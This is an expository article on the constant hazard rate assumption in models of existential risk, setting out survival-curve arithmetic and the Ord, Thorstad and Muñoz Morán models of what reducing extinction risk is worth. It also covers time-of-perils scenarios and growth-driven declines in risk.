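# The constant hazard rate assumption in models of existential risk

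## Hazard rates and survival curves

The constant hazard rate assumption is that the probability of human extinction is the same in every century, however long humanity has already lasted. Philosophers and economists make this simplification when they estimate the value of humanity's future and of protecting it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, built a simple model on this assumption. David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, used the model to dispute the common view that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. In the model, reducing today's risk by a given fraction is no more valuable when that risk is high.

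### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means that no humans are left. Existential catastrophe is a wider term, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses for both extinction and "the permanent and drastic destruction of [the] potential for desirable future development" of intelligent life that began on Earth. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) likewise includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

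The models in this debate treat every existential catastrophe as extinction. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gives three reasons for doing so: many of the estimates he examines have the same restriction, the value left after a non-extinction catastrophe may be comparatively small, and modelling such outcomes adds considerable complexity. But a published estimate of existential catastrophe includes outcomes in which people live on, so using it in these models overstates the chance that humanity dies out. The user can avoid this error by reading "survival" in the model as survival with humanity's potential intact.

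### From a hazard to a survival curve

The hazard rate, r, is the probability of extinction in a period, given that humanity has survived to the start of that period. The period is a century unless stated otherwise. Thorstad calls the hazard rate "period risk".

The hazard rate for a century is conditional on humanity surviving to the start of it, so it can differ from the probability, seen from today, that extinction happens in that century. If the hazard is 20% in every century, the probability of extinction in the second century is only 16% (0.8 × 0.2), because there is a 20% chance that humanity doesn't survive the first. The hazard in the second century is still 20%, because it assumes that humanity has survived the first.

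To find the chance of surviving several centuries, multiply the chances of surviving each one. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, writes the probability of reaching the end of century t as

P(t) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_t).

The survival curve plots P(t) against time. It starts at 1 and never rises. Its complement, 1 − P(t), is the cumulative risk, the probability that extinction has happened by time t. If the hazard is constant, the product simplifies to (1 − r)^t, and the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N. A constant hazard of 20% per century therefore gives a cumulative risk of 36% over two centuries and 89% over ten.

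The same curve gives the expected length of the future. Each century adds one to the total if humanity completes it, so the expected number of completed centuries is the sum of the survival probabilities, (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + ⋯, a geometric series that equals (1 − r)/r.

If the risk per century is r = 1/6, as in one round of Russian roulette, the expected number of further centuries is (5/6)/(1/6) = 5. The chance of lasting ten centuries is about 16%, and the chance of lasting a million years, or 10,000 centuries, is (5/6)^10,000, which is about 10^-792.

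A constant hazard is also memoryless. If humanity survived a thousand centuries at r = 1/6, the expected number of further centuries would still be five, as it was at the start, and nothing people had learned or built would have made them any safer.

Lower hazard rates give longer futures, but Sittler calculates that even at 1% per century the expected duration is only 99 centuries, and half of this expectation comes from the first 69. He concludes that unless the hazard rate r is extremely low, a model of this kind concerns the next hundreds of thousands of years, or at most millions, and has almost nothing to do with billions.

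Mixing up the hazard and the cumulative risk can make an enormous change look like a small one. Thorstad shows this with an example of Bostrom's, in which Earth supports a population of a billion for a billion years. That comes to 10^16 lives of a hundred years each, and Bostrom infers that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. This is a cut in cumulative risk over ten million centuries. Under a constant hazard, humanity would have a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long only if the hazard were below two in a million per century. Many longtermists, who give the far future great weight in deciding what to do now, put the risk this century at 15 to 20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher.

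### Changing the unit of time

Some authors give risks per century and others per year. The annual hazard that matches a century hazard r is the rate that leaves the same chance of survival after a hundred repetitions:

annual hazard = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/100).

A 20% risk over a century corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 0.22% a year. Dividing 20% by a hundred gives 0.20%, which compounds to only 18% over the century. The error is small when the risk is small, but it grows with the risk. A 50% risk over a century corresponds to 0.69% a year, whereas division gives 0.50%.

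The choice of unit also slightly affects the expected duration, because the expression (1 − r)/r counts only completed periods. A 20% hazard per century gives four completed centuries, or 400 years. The same hazard in annual steps gives about 448 years, because it includes the years completed in the final, unfinished century. Two estimates may therefore differ by about half a century only because they use different units.

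### Where the risk figures come from

People most often cite Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. It rests mainly on judgement about technologies that have no track record of causing extinction. The largest part is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from artificial intelligence. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explains that he gets this number from about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity fails to stay in charge of its future. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30.

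The forum essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that each of these numbers could easily be three times too high or too low, and finds even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. If the margin applies to the total, the risk this century is between about 6% and 50%. Held constant, those hazards give expected futures of 17 centuries and one century. Ord's estimate of one in six also reflects his expectation that humanity will take the danger seriously and respond. Without a response, he thinks the risk would be about twice as high.

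Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, the paper that set out his challenge, cites two more estimates besides Ord's. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance that civilisation would collapse by the same date. The three estimates are for different outcomes, and only the conference estimate is for extinction itself. Thorstad uses 20% as a round figure for what he calls existential risk pessimism, the view that risk this century is very high.

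Natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, are the one area with a long record, since *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural hazard had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99^2,000, or about two in a billion, so the true rate must have been much lower. Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues a bound of about one in 2,000 per century, but he said one in 1,000 in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his book. The two bounds are compatible, and the choice between them depends on how much luck one allows for. Humanity would have had about a 37% chance of surviving this long at a rate of one in 2,000, and about a 14% chance at one in 1,000. Ord's own estimate of total natural risk is lower still, at about one in 10,000 per century.

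This inference itself assumes that the hazard has been roughly constant, or at least has not been rising. That assumption is reasonable for asteroids, but the inference puts no limit on the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which nobody faced for nearly all of those 2,000 centuries.

The *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would cease to exist, and used it as a discount rate. Over a century this compounds to 9.5%, which is much closer to Ord's estimate than the annual figure might seem.

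The table shows what each figure would imply if it held in every future century. Ord does not claim that his figure of one in six applies to every century.

| Constant hazard per century | Per year | Expected further centuries | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Thorstad's round figure) | 0.22% | 4 | 11% | 10^-969 |
| 1 in 6 (Ord, this century) | 0.18% | 5 | 16% | 10^-792 |
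| 9.5% (*Stern Review*) | 0.1% | 9.5 | 37% | 10^-435 |
| 1% (for comparison) | 0.01% | 99 | 90% | 10^-44 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Ord, natural risk only) | 0.0001% | 9,999 | 99.9% | 37% |

### Why modellers hold the hazard constant

The most obvious reason to assume a constant hazard rate is convenience. The general survival curve needs a separate hazard rate for every future century, and nobody has a list of those rates. With a single rate r, the infinite sum of survival probabilities becomes (1 − r)/r, which makes it easy to see how the result changes with the risk. If every century of human existence has the same value, v, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r.

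A constant hazard rate is a strong assumption, though it can also look like the neutral choice to someone who has an estimate for this century and no idea whether later centuries will be safer or more dangerous. The survival curve in the table is justified only if we know that the hazard will never change, which is different from not knowing which way it will move.

Economists have a further reason to assume a constant hazard, because it behaves exactly like a discount rate. Discounting the future at a rate d per century divides the value of century t by (1 + d)^t, while a constant hazard r per century multiplies it by (1 − r)^t. These are identical when d = r/(1 − r), so a 20% hazard is equivalent to discounting at 25% per century. An economist can therefore include extinction risk in a standard cost-benefit calculation by changing the discount rate, as the *Stern Review* did. Many economists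 and philosophers think it wrong to care less about people merely because they will live later, but this objection does not apply to discounting for the chance that those people will never exist.

These reasons are methodological and do not show that the actual hazard rate is constant. Sittler uses an analogy from Bostrom to describe how it might be. Inventing is like drawing balls from a giant urn. Most are white or grey, but a black ball is a discovery that would very likely end civilisation. If the urn is bottomless, people draw new balls every century, and even if they have learned to live safely with all their earlier inventions, they are still exposed to the next one. This makes it plausible that the risk never goes away. For the risk to stay constant, people would also have to keep drawing at the same rate, with the same share of black balls in the urn and the same chance of surviving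 one.

### "This century" and "every century"

The most common mistake with these figures is to read Ord's "one in six this century" as "one in six every century", a claim he argues against at length. He calls the present period the Precipice and thinks it can last only a handful of centuries because of the arithmetic above. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if the risk stays the same or keeps rising, "you just can't survive that many centuries with a risk like this", so humanity must either reduce the risk or fail. The book's introduction also calls the situation unsustainable and expects it to be resolved within the next few centuries. Although the constant hazard model is his, Ord does not believe the hazard is constant. He expects what Thorstad, following Carl Sagan, calls a time of perils, a dangerous period followed by lasting safety for those who survive it.

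Thorstad's wording has moved between the two readings. An earlier online version of his argument defined pessimism as the view that *per-century* risk is very high, and cited Ord and the Oxford conference in support. A reader objected that those estimates stop at about 2100, and doubted that the people who made them expected anything like 20% in later centuries. Thorstad agreed that the wording was a bit misleading. He said he had used "this century" in his first draft, but readers complained about that too, because he had to repeat "constant risk" so often that everyone guessed the paper's conclusion before reaching it. *High risk, low reward* returns to "this century" and states constancy as a separate assumption of the model. This is clearer because a reader can accept the 20% and still reject the assumption.

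Another of Ord's estimates shows how much the two readings differ. He gives humanity about an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. A constant hazard of one in six per century would bring the chance of survival below one half within four centuries, and towards zero after that. Ord's two estimates together imply that if humanity survives the next hundred years, the total risk over all the time that follows is about 40%.

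## Calculating the value of risk reduction when the hazard is constant

The quickest way to value a reduction in extinction risk ignores time. Let A be the value of the future if humanity reaches its full potential, and R the total risk that it never does. The expected value of the future is then (1 − R)A, so lowering R by one percentage point is worth 1% of A. Since A could include the value of billions of years, even 1% of it is worth far more than almost anything else people could achieve. Sittler calls this the trivial model, a name he takes from Ord. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord gives the intuition that acting against a near-term catastrophe can have an expected value proportional to all of humanity's long-term potential.

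Sittler objects that the trivial model assigns no value to partial success, so a civilisation that flourishes for a thousand centuries and then dies out is worth nothing. R is also very hard to estimate, because it covers every danger humanity will ever face, and it is harder still to estimate how much anyone today could change it. A hurried user may substitute this century's risk for R.

Ord puts existential risk at one in six this century and about one half over all time. On these figures, halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century from 10/12 to 11/12, and the chance of lasting success from 50% to 55%. Someone who used this century's risk as R would value the same action at 8.3 percentage points instead of five. The error is modest here because Ord expects later risk to be low. If the hazard stayed at one in six per century, the chance of lasting even a thousand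 centuries would be about 10^-79, and halving this century's risk would raise that chance by only a tenth of its value.

### The constant hazard model

Ord's alternative adds up the value of the future one century at a time. Every century has the same value v and the same hazard r, and nothing after extinction has any value, so the future is worth v(1 − r)/r. That is 4v at a hazard of 20% and 999v at a hazard of 0.1%.

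Suppose that people now reduce this century's hazard by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and that later centuries stay as dangerous as before. To find what this is worth, split the value of the future into the chance of surviving this century and the value of having survived it. Survivors have gained one century, worth v, and face a future worth v(1 − r)/r, just as people did at the start. Together these come to v/r. So:

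value without the action = (1 − r) × v/r

value with the action = (1 − (1 − f)r) × v/r

difference = fr × v/r = fv

The hazard cancels out. A 10% relative reduction is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is high or low.

| Hazard in every century | Chance of surviving this century, before and after a 10% cut | Value of surviving it | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% → 82% | 5v | 0.1v |
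| 2% | 98% → 98.2% | 50v | 0.1v |
| 0.2% | 99.8% → 99.82% | 500v | 0.1v |

A 10% cut removes a lot of probability when the risk is high, but the future it saves is short, while at low risk the future is long but there is little probability to remove. Sittler quotes Ord's comment that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes". Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v.

The abstract of Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) describes the value of risk reduction on this model as "large, but not overwhelming". Halving this century's risk would be worth half a century of civilisation. Ord thought this roughly matched the difficulty of the task, which might mean giving up new technologies or living with much stronger surveillance. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers an action that cuts this century's risk by only one trillionth. If ten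 billion people live in the century, that is worth about a hundredth of one life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

### How the model reached print

Ord did not publish his 2014 draft, but he shared his work on the model privately. Sittler's 2018 paper, which starts from Ord's work, made the derivation available to others. Sittler now goes by Tom Adamczewski, so later references to Adamczewski's model are to the same work. Ord included the model in Appendix E of *The Precipice* in 2020.

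Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, called this model the Ord-Adamczewski model and used it to argue against prioritizing existential risk reduction. The later version, *High risk, low reward*, appeared in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and added calculations for faster growth in value. These works share one derivation, so their agreement on the result fv isn't independent support for it.

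The formula for the value of the future differs between presentations. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives Ord's model as v/r, although the sum printed beside that formula comes to v(1 − r)/r. The first expression is larger by v because it counts the full value of the century in which extinction occurs. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv under either convention.

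### Relative and absolute reductions

Muñoz Morán lists six assumptions in the base model: value is constant, risk is constant, there is no value after extinction, the action removes a fraction of the risk, the action affects only this century, and a century is the shortest unit of time. Changing them one at a time shows how much each contributes to the result.

Thorstad considers the objection that comparing fractional reductions is unfair. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% may be much harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so perhaps a modeller should compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. An absolute reduction of f, from r to r − f, is worth fv/r. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is then worth 0.005v when the hazard is 20% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%. This weakens the pessimist's case further, because the same cut is worth a hundred times less in the more dangerous world.

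For a single hazard, the two formulas agree. A 10% relative reduction from 20% is an absolute reduction of two percentage points, and both formulas value it at 0.1v. The choice of formula matters only when comparing what the same effort would achieve against different hazards. Sittler thinks that a percentage point becomes harder to remove when few remain, which favours measuring reductions as fractions of the risk, and Muñoz Morán keeps the fractional assumption for the same reason. In this model, high risk would make the work more valuable only if the same effort removed a larger fraction of a high risk than of a low one.

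### Growth in value

Future centuries may hold more people, with longer and better lives, so v may grow. Ord and Sittler considered linear growth, in which the hundredth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one. Thorstad added quadratic growth, in which that century is worth 100² times as much, and cubic growth. The cubic case corresponds to a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a fixed speed, since the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time.

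| Growth in value | Value of a relative reduction f | 10% cut at r = 20% | 10% cut at r = 2% | 10% cut at r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | fv/r | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ | 60.5v | 73,505v | 7.5 × 10^7 v |

Growth makes the cut in risk more valuable in every case, but far more so in safer worlds, because a civilisation at high risk probably won't survive long enough to benefit much from lasting growth. Under linear growth, the cut is worth 100 times more when the risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%. The ratio is 11,100 under quadratic growth and more than a million under cubic growth.

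Even the 60.5v figure depends on expansion starting soon. At a 20% hazard, the thirteenth century from now contributes the most to it. Humanity has about a 5% chance of completing that century, which is worth nearly 2,200v in the cubic model. Thorstad doubts that such growth is likely, because demographers project that the world's population will shrink and because growing this way would require a civilisation determined to settle in every direction at once.

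If value grows exponentially by at least r/(1 − r) per century, the growth fully offsets the hazard and the expected value of the future is infinite. At a hazard of 20%, the threshold is 25% per century, or 0.22% a year. Thorstad rejects endless exponential growth as implausible because, at 2.1% a year, income per person would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. Sittler likewise takes cubic growth to be the most that physics allows in the long run. If growth eventually stops, the value of risk reduction is again modest. Suppose value grew by 25% a century for a hundred centuries and then levelled off. Each later century would be worth about five billion times v, but at a hazard of 20%, cutting this century's hazard by 10% would be worth only 2.6v.

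However, the timing of growth matters more than its final size. Muñoz Morán also models growth that is fast at first and then reaches a ceiling. In an extreme case, every century after the present one is worth a million times v. A 10% cut is then worth about 80,000v at a hazard of 20% and about 100,000v at 0.2%. Pessimism still doesn't make the cut more valuable, but it lowers the value by only about a fifth, and 80,000v could reasonably be called astronomical. Thorstad's results for growth therefore depend on the growth being gradual.

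### Reductions that last

The base model also assumes that the reduction in risk ends with the century. Muñoz Morán uses the term "persistence" for how long an action lowers the risk, and gives the example of a law restricting AI computing power that people expect a new government to overturn after five years. If the hazard were otherwise constant and each year of existence had the same value, halving the hazard for those five years would be worth about two and a half years of human existence.

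The effects of some actions might last much longer. Ord suggested that arms control methods developed for nuclear weapons could carry over to later dangers, and that stable institutions for handling new risks could remain valuable across the future. Under a constant hazard, though, even complete safety for N centuries is worth only N times v, because the old hazard returns afterwards.

Reducing the hazard by a fraction f in every future century is worth (f/(1 − f)) × v/r. Thorstad calculates that a permanent 10% cut, from a hazard of 20% to 18%, is worth five-ninths of v. It raises the expected future from 4 centuries to about 4.56. Most of this gain comes from the first few centuries of the cut, since a 10% cut lasting five centuries would be worth 0.35v and one lasting ten would be worth 0.48v.

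A permanent 90% cut would be worth 45v, and the value grows without limit as f approaches 100%, since a world with no risk would last forever. Thorstad knows of no proposal that could achieve this. A permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of v when the starting hazard is 20%, but about 56v when it is 0.2%.

### Thorstad's conclusion

People who accept existential risk pessimism often take it as a reason to accept the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways to reduce existential risk have astronomical value. Thorstad concludes that pessimism instead undermines the thesis. In the base model, a relative reduction in risk is worth no more when risk is high, and with absolute reductions, gradual growth or permanent effects, the same reduction is worth less.

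Thorstad reaches this conclusion without rejecting any of the ethical views that usually support work on existential risk. He grants that future people matter as much as present ones, that a larger population of happy people is better, and that small probabilities of large gains count in full. A pessimist who disagrees must therefore dispute the model's assumptions about risk and growth. Thorstad sets no numerical threshold for "astronomical", and he accepts that reducing existential risk could still be quite valuable. He claims that pessimists have less reason than they think to prioritize it over problems such as global poverty.

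### Separating present from later risk

In the constant hazard model, anyone who is pessimistic about this century must be equally pessimistic about every later one. Sittler's derivation starts without this constraint. He uses two hazards, one for this century and another, r(later), for every century after it, and finds that each unit of present risk removed adds 1/r(later) centuries to the expected future. He introduces the constraint afterwards, when he sets the two hazards equal to keep the model simple.

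If they stay separate, surviving this century is worth v/r(later), and a relative reduction f removes f × r(now) of extinction probability. The value of the reduction is

f × r(now) × v/r(later).

High risk now makes the reduction *more* valuable, because there is more probability to remove. High risk later makes it less valuable, because there is less future to save. A 10% relative reduction this century has these values:

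| | Later hazard 20% | Later hazard 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Present hazard 20% | 0.1v | 10v |
| Present hazard 0.2% | 0.001v | 0.1v |

The constant hazard model allows only the two cells in which the present and later hazards match, and both contain 0.1v. Risk appears irrelevant because changing the constant rate changes both hazards at once, and the effects cancel. Someone who raises their estimate of this century's risk from 0.2% to 20% but keeps the same estimate for later centuries should value the reduction a hundred times more highly.

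The gap is wider with Ord's estimates. Halving a present risk of one in six lowers the probability of extinction from 1/6 to 1/12. If later centuries also have a hazard of one in six, the future this saves is worth 6v, so the reduction is worth 0.5v. If the later hazard is one in 10,000, Ord's estimate of natural risk alone, that future is worth 10,000v and the reduction is worth about 833v. The two cases differ only in the later hazard, since both assume the same present risk, the same reduction, and a constant value per century.

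The same reasoning works for any sequence of later hazards. The value of reducing risk this century is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the expected value of the future if humanity survives the century. Muñoz Morán's general formula gives that expected value as a sum over all later periods. An estimate of this century's risk provides only the first factor.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also uses a single hazard rate, in an economic model of how extinction risk affects people's patience. Parents who care about their descendants can partly offset the risk of their own death by having children, but nobody can offset extinction this way. The extinction hazard therefore acts as a discount rate on everything in the future. A benefit 50 years away keeps about 61% of its weight if the hazard is 1% a year, and about 36% if it is 2%. Growiec and Prettner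 conclude that people who come to believe the risk is higher will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction.

Growiec and Prettner's model has the same hazard in every period, so anyone who learns that the danger is greater now must also believe that the increase is permanent. If the danger were greater only for the next decade, people would have no reason to discount more steeply after it. The model doesn't include a decision about whether to pay for prevention. Growiec and Prettner infer from the higher discount rate that people have less incentive to pay for it, but they allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure will lower the hazard. This exception is broad, because the purpose of prevention is to lower the hazard.

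## Calculating the value when the hazard falls

### A dangerous period followed by safety

The formula with separate hazards assumed that the danger ends with this century. In Thorstad's time of perils model it can last longer. Humanity faces a high hazard r for N centuries and then, if it survives them, a much lower hazard in every later century. This later hazard is the post-peril risk, r(post). In *High risk, low reward*, the value of reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is

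fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × V(safe),

where V(safe) = v(1 − r(post))/r(post) is the value of the future once the danger has passed.

The first term is the value of the extra centuries people live through in the dangerous period. It can't exceed fv, the value of the same cut under a constant hazard, so any very large result has to come from the second term, the value of a better chance of reaching safety. The second term is the product of the extinction probability removed this century, fr, the chance of surviving the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, and the value of the safe future.

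If the hazard is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, a 10% cut removes two percentage points of risk. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the second century, and the safe future is worth 9,999v. The second term is therefore 0.02 × 0.8 × 9,999v, or about 160v, while the first is 0.036v.

Thorstad's results for a 10% cut at a hazard of 20% are as follows, with the chance of surviving the dangerous period added:

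| Dangerous centuries (N) | Chance of surviving them | Post-peril risk 1% | Post-peril risk 0.1% | Post-peril risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 | 33% | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 | 11% | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

(Thorstad's prose gives the post-peril risk in the 160v case as 0.1%, but the formula gives 160v at 0.01%, as his table does.)

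Thorstad concludes that a time of perils can support the astronomical value thesis only if the dangerous period is short and the post-peril risk is very low. To illustrate the need for a short period, he imagines a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, and a long and happy life is likely to follow, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. If it lasts a year, the chance of surviving is about 4 × 10^-36 whatever the person does, and it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

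Higher present risk can make a reduction more valuable in this model, but only up to a point. The second term is largest when r = 1/N, which is 50% for two dangerous centuries and 2% for fifty. With two dangerous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.01%, a 10% cut is worth about 2v if the hazard during them is 0.2% and 160v if it is 20%. With fifty, the same cut is worth about 7.5v at a hazard of 2% and only 0.1v at 20%. A high risk this century therefore makes the cut very valuable only if the danger will end soon.

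Growth in value matters much more if the hazard later falls. In Muñoz Morán's default scenarios, cubic growth multiplies the value of a one-year reduction in risk by about 700 under a constant hazard, but by about six million under a time of perils. Thorstad accepts that with growth included, the value in his 160v case may well be astronomical.

### Gradual decline and repeated dangers

The hazard might also fall gradually. Muñoz Morán models this as

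r(t) = r₀e^(−λt) + r∞,

where r₀ is the part of the risk that disappears over time, λ is the speed at which it does so, and r∞ is a floor that remains for ever.

The speed of the decline matters as much as the length of the dangerous period did in Thorstad's model. Suppose the hazard starts at 20% per century and declines towards a floor of 0.01%. If the part above the floor halves every century, a 10% cut this century is worth about 160v, roughly the same as when two dangerous centuries are followed by sudden safety. If it halves every ten centuries, the cut is worth about 11v, and if it halves every fifty, only about 0.1v. In Muñoz Morán's default scenario with exponential decay, a one-year reduction is worth only 5% more than under a constant hazard. An estimate that assumes declining risk without specifying the rate of decline therefore leaves out the most important number.

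Risk could also rise again after it falls. Muñoz Morán calls a period of unusually high risk a "great filter", and models a future in which such periods alternate with safer ones. A time of perils is the case with a single filter. Adding a second filter lowers the value of a one-year reduction by a little under a fifth in the default scenarios, about as much as a one-in-five chance of humanity dying out at that filter would. Nine further filters of that size would leave 13% of the value of the future beyond them.

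Whether to delay a danger depends on how it arises. Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as humanity remains in some condition, such as being exposed to asteroids or having nuclear weapons. A transition risk comes from a single event, such as the introduction of a dangerous technology. On a survival curve with a logarithmic vertical axis, a constant state risk appears as a straight downward line and a transition risk as a sudden drop.

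Reducing a state risk early is better than making the same reduction later, because people live under the lower hazard for longer. By contrast, delaying a transition doesn't change the chance of surviving to a distant date, if the transition still happens before that date, is equally dangerous whenever it happens, and has no effect on later hazards. Sandberg would put off a transition indefinitely if it didn't reduce state risk. If it did, he would want it sooner, provided that haste didn't make it more dangerous.

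*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) applies the same distinction to the pace of AI development. An AI system creates a hazard every month it is in use, while training a more capable one creates a hazard that depends on the size of the advance. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so it increases the total hazard from use and leaves the hazard from training unchanged. Slower development can still reduce the combined total if people use the extra time for safety research.

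### How long the reduction lasts

Muñoz Morán considers a measure that halves the hazard for five years. Without it, the annual hazard is 0.22% for a century, which adds up to a 20% risk, and 0.01% after that. The measure lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.56 percentage points. Over a horizon of 10,000 years, the future it protects has an expected length of about 5,100 years, so the measure is worth 28.6 years of human existence at its present value. Under a constant hazard, the same measure was worth only about two and a half years.

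The result is sensitive to the 10,000-year limit and the post-peril risk. Without the limit, the measure would be worth about 45 years. The post-peril risk of 0.01% per year is about 1% per century, a hundred times the lowest risk in Thorstad's table. At 0.01% per century and with no time limit, the measure would be worth about 4,500 years.

Making a risk reduction last longer adds the most value while the hazard is high. In Muñoz Morán's time of perils scenario with constant value, a reduction lasting 50 years is worth 50 times as much as one lasting one year. Extending it from 50 years to 500 multiplies its value by only slightly more than two, because the hazard is low in most of the extra years.

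Thorstad's 160v case shows the same pattern. If the 10% cut covers both dangerous centuries, its value rises to about 324v. Each safe century it covers after that adds less than 0.1v. But a permanent cut would be worth about 1,070v, because it also lowers the post-peril risk from 0.01% to 0.009% forever, which lengthens the safe future.

Repeated filters are another reason to value persistence. For a reduction that lasts 2,000 years, Muñoz Morán's scenario with two filters gives a higher value than the one with a single filter, because the reduction is still in effect when the second danger arrives.

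He doubts that the effects of many actions last so long, because political and technological change can undo them, and he suggests that they are unlikely to persist for more than 50 years. Someone else might also have done the same thing later. If a government passes a law that would reduce risk for ten years, but another government would have passed it five years later anyway, counting all ten years overstates what the first government achieved.

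### When humanity could survive for ever

Any fixed floor above zero on the hazard rate makes eventual extinction certain. At Muñoz Morán's floor of 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving another million years is about 4 × 10^-44. A floor that looks low over a century can therefore rule out nearly all of the long future that the estimate was meant to include.

There is some chance of surviving forever if and only if the sum of all future hazards is finite and no single hazard is 100%. When the hazards are small, the chance of surviving all of them is close to e^(−H), where H is their sum, so it goes to zero if H grows without limit.

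The table compares four hazards that all start at 20% in the first century.

| Hazard in century n | Hazard in the tenth century | Sum of all hazards | Chance of lasting 1,000 centuries | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | infinite | 10^-97 | 0 |
| 20%/n | 2% | infinite | 22% | 0 |
| 20%/n² | 0.2% | 0.33 | 70% | 70% |
| Halves each century | 0.04% | 0.40 | 65% | 65% |

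The hazard doesn't have to fall exponentially to leave a chance of permanent survival. Dividing 20% by the square of the century number gives a better chance than halving the hazard each century, because the hazard falls faster at the start, to 5% in the second century instead of 10%. If 20% is divided by the century number alone, the hazard falls too slowly. It still approaches zero, but the sum of the hazards grows without limit, so extinction eventually comes.

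Sandberg gives one way the hazard could fall fast enough. If the population grows exponentially and disasters do not grow with it, a disaster big enough to kill everyone becomes exponentially less likely. The argument fails if disasters grow in proportion to the population or strike everywhere at once.

If humanity has a chance of lasting forever, every century is worth v, and there is no final date, then the expected value of the future is infinite, and so is the value of any cut in this century's risk. Muñoz Morán avoids this result because the hazard in all of his scenarios stays above a positive floor.

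If the hazard falls to zero, an estimate needs a final date or some other limit on total value. It can also give the change in the chance of lasting success, as the trivial model does. When the hazard halves each century, a 10% cut this century raises that chance from 65.0% to 66.7%.

### Richer societies may buy more safety

The models above assume that the hazard falls, without giving a cause. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed one in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019). He argued that economic growth may first raise existential risk and later lower it, and he called this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve. The name comes from the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution rises as countries industrialise and falls once they are rich enough to pay for a cleaner environment.

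As people grow richer, they gain less from each further increase in consumption and have more to lose if humanity dies out. At some point, they benefit more from spending on safety than from spending on consumption. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this shift as a "pivot to safety", in which a wealthy society accepts slower growth for a better chance of survival.

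Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the model with the Oxford economist Philip Trammell. In the version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, the hazard at any moment is

hazard = k × A^α × x^β.

Here k is a constant and A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume. Society consumes a share x of this maximum and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. A higher α means technology adds more to the hazard, and a higher β means giving up consumption does more to reduce it.

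A planner chooses x to maximise expected wellbeing. At first people are poor and the planner gives up no consumption, so the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption. Whether the hazard then falls fast enough depends on two conditions.

- **β must be greater than α.** Society can then lower the hazard without becoming poorer, by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. Otherwise only a continuing fall in consumption could bring the hazard down.
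- **γ must be greater than 1.** This number measures how quickly people's gains from extra consumption shrink. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

The planner weighs the gain from consuming 1% more against the extra risk to everything in the future. When γ is greater than 1, that gain shrinks towards zero while the value of the future levels off, so the planner accepts less and less risk and the hazard falls exponentially. When γ is 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. This is too slow, as in the 20%/n case above. When γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero.

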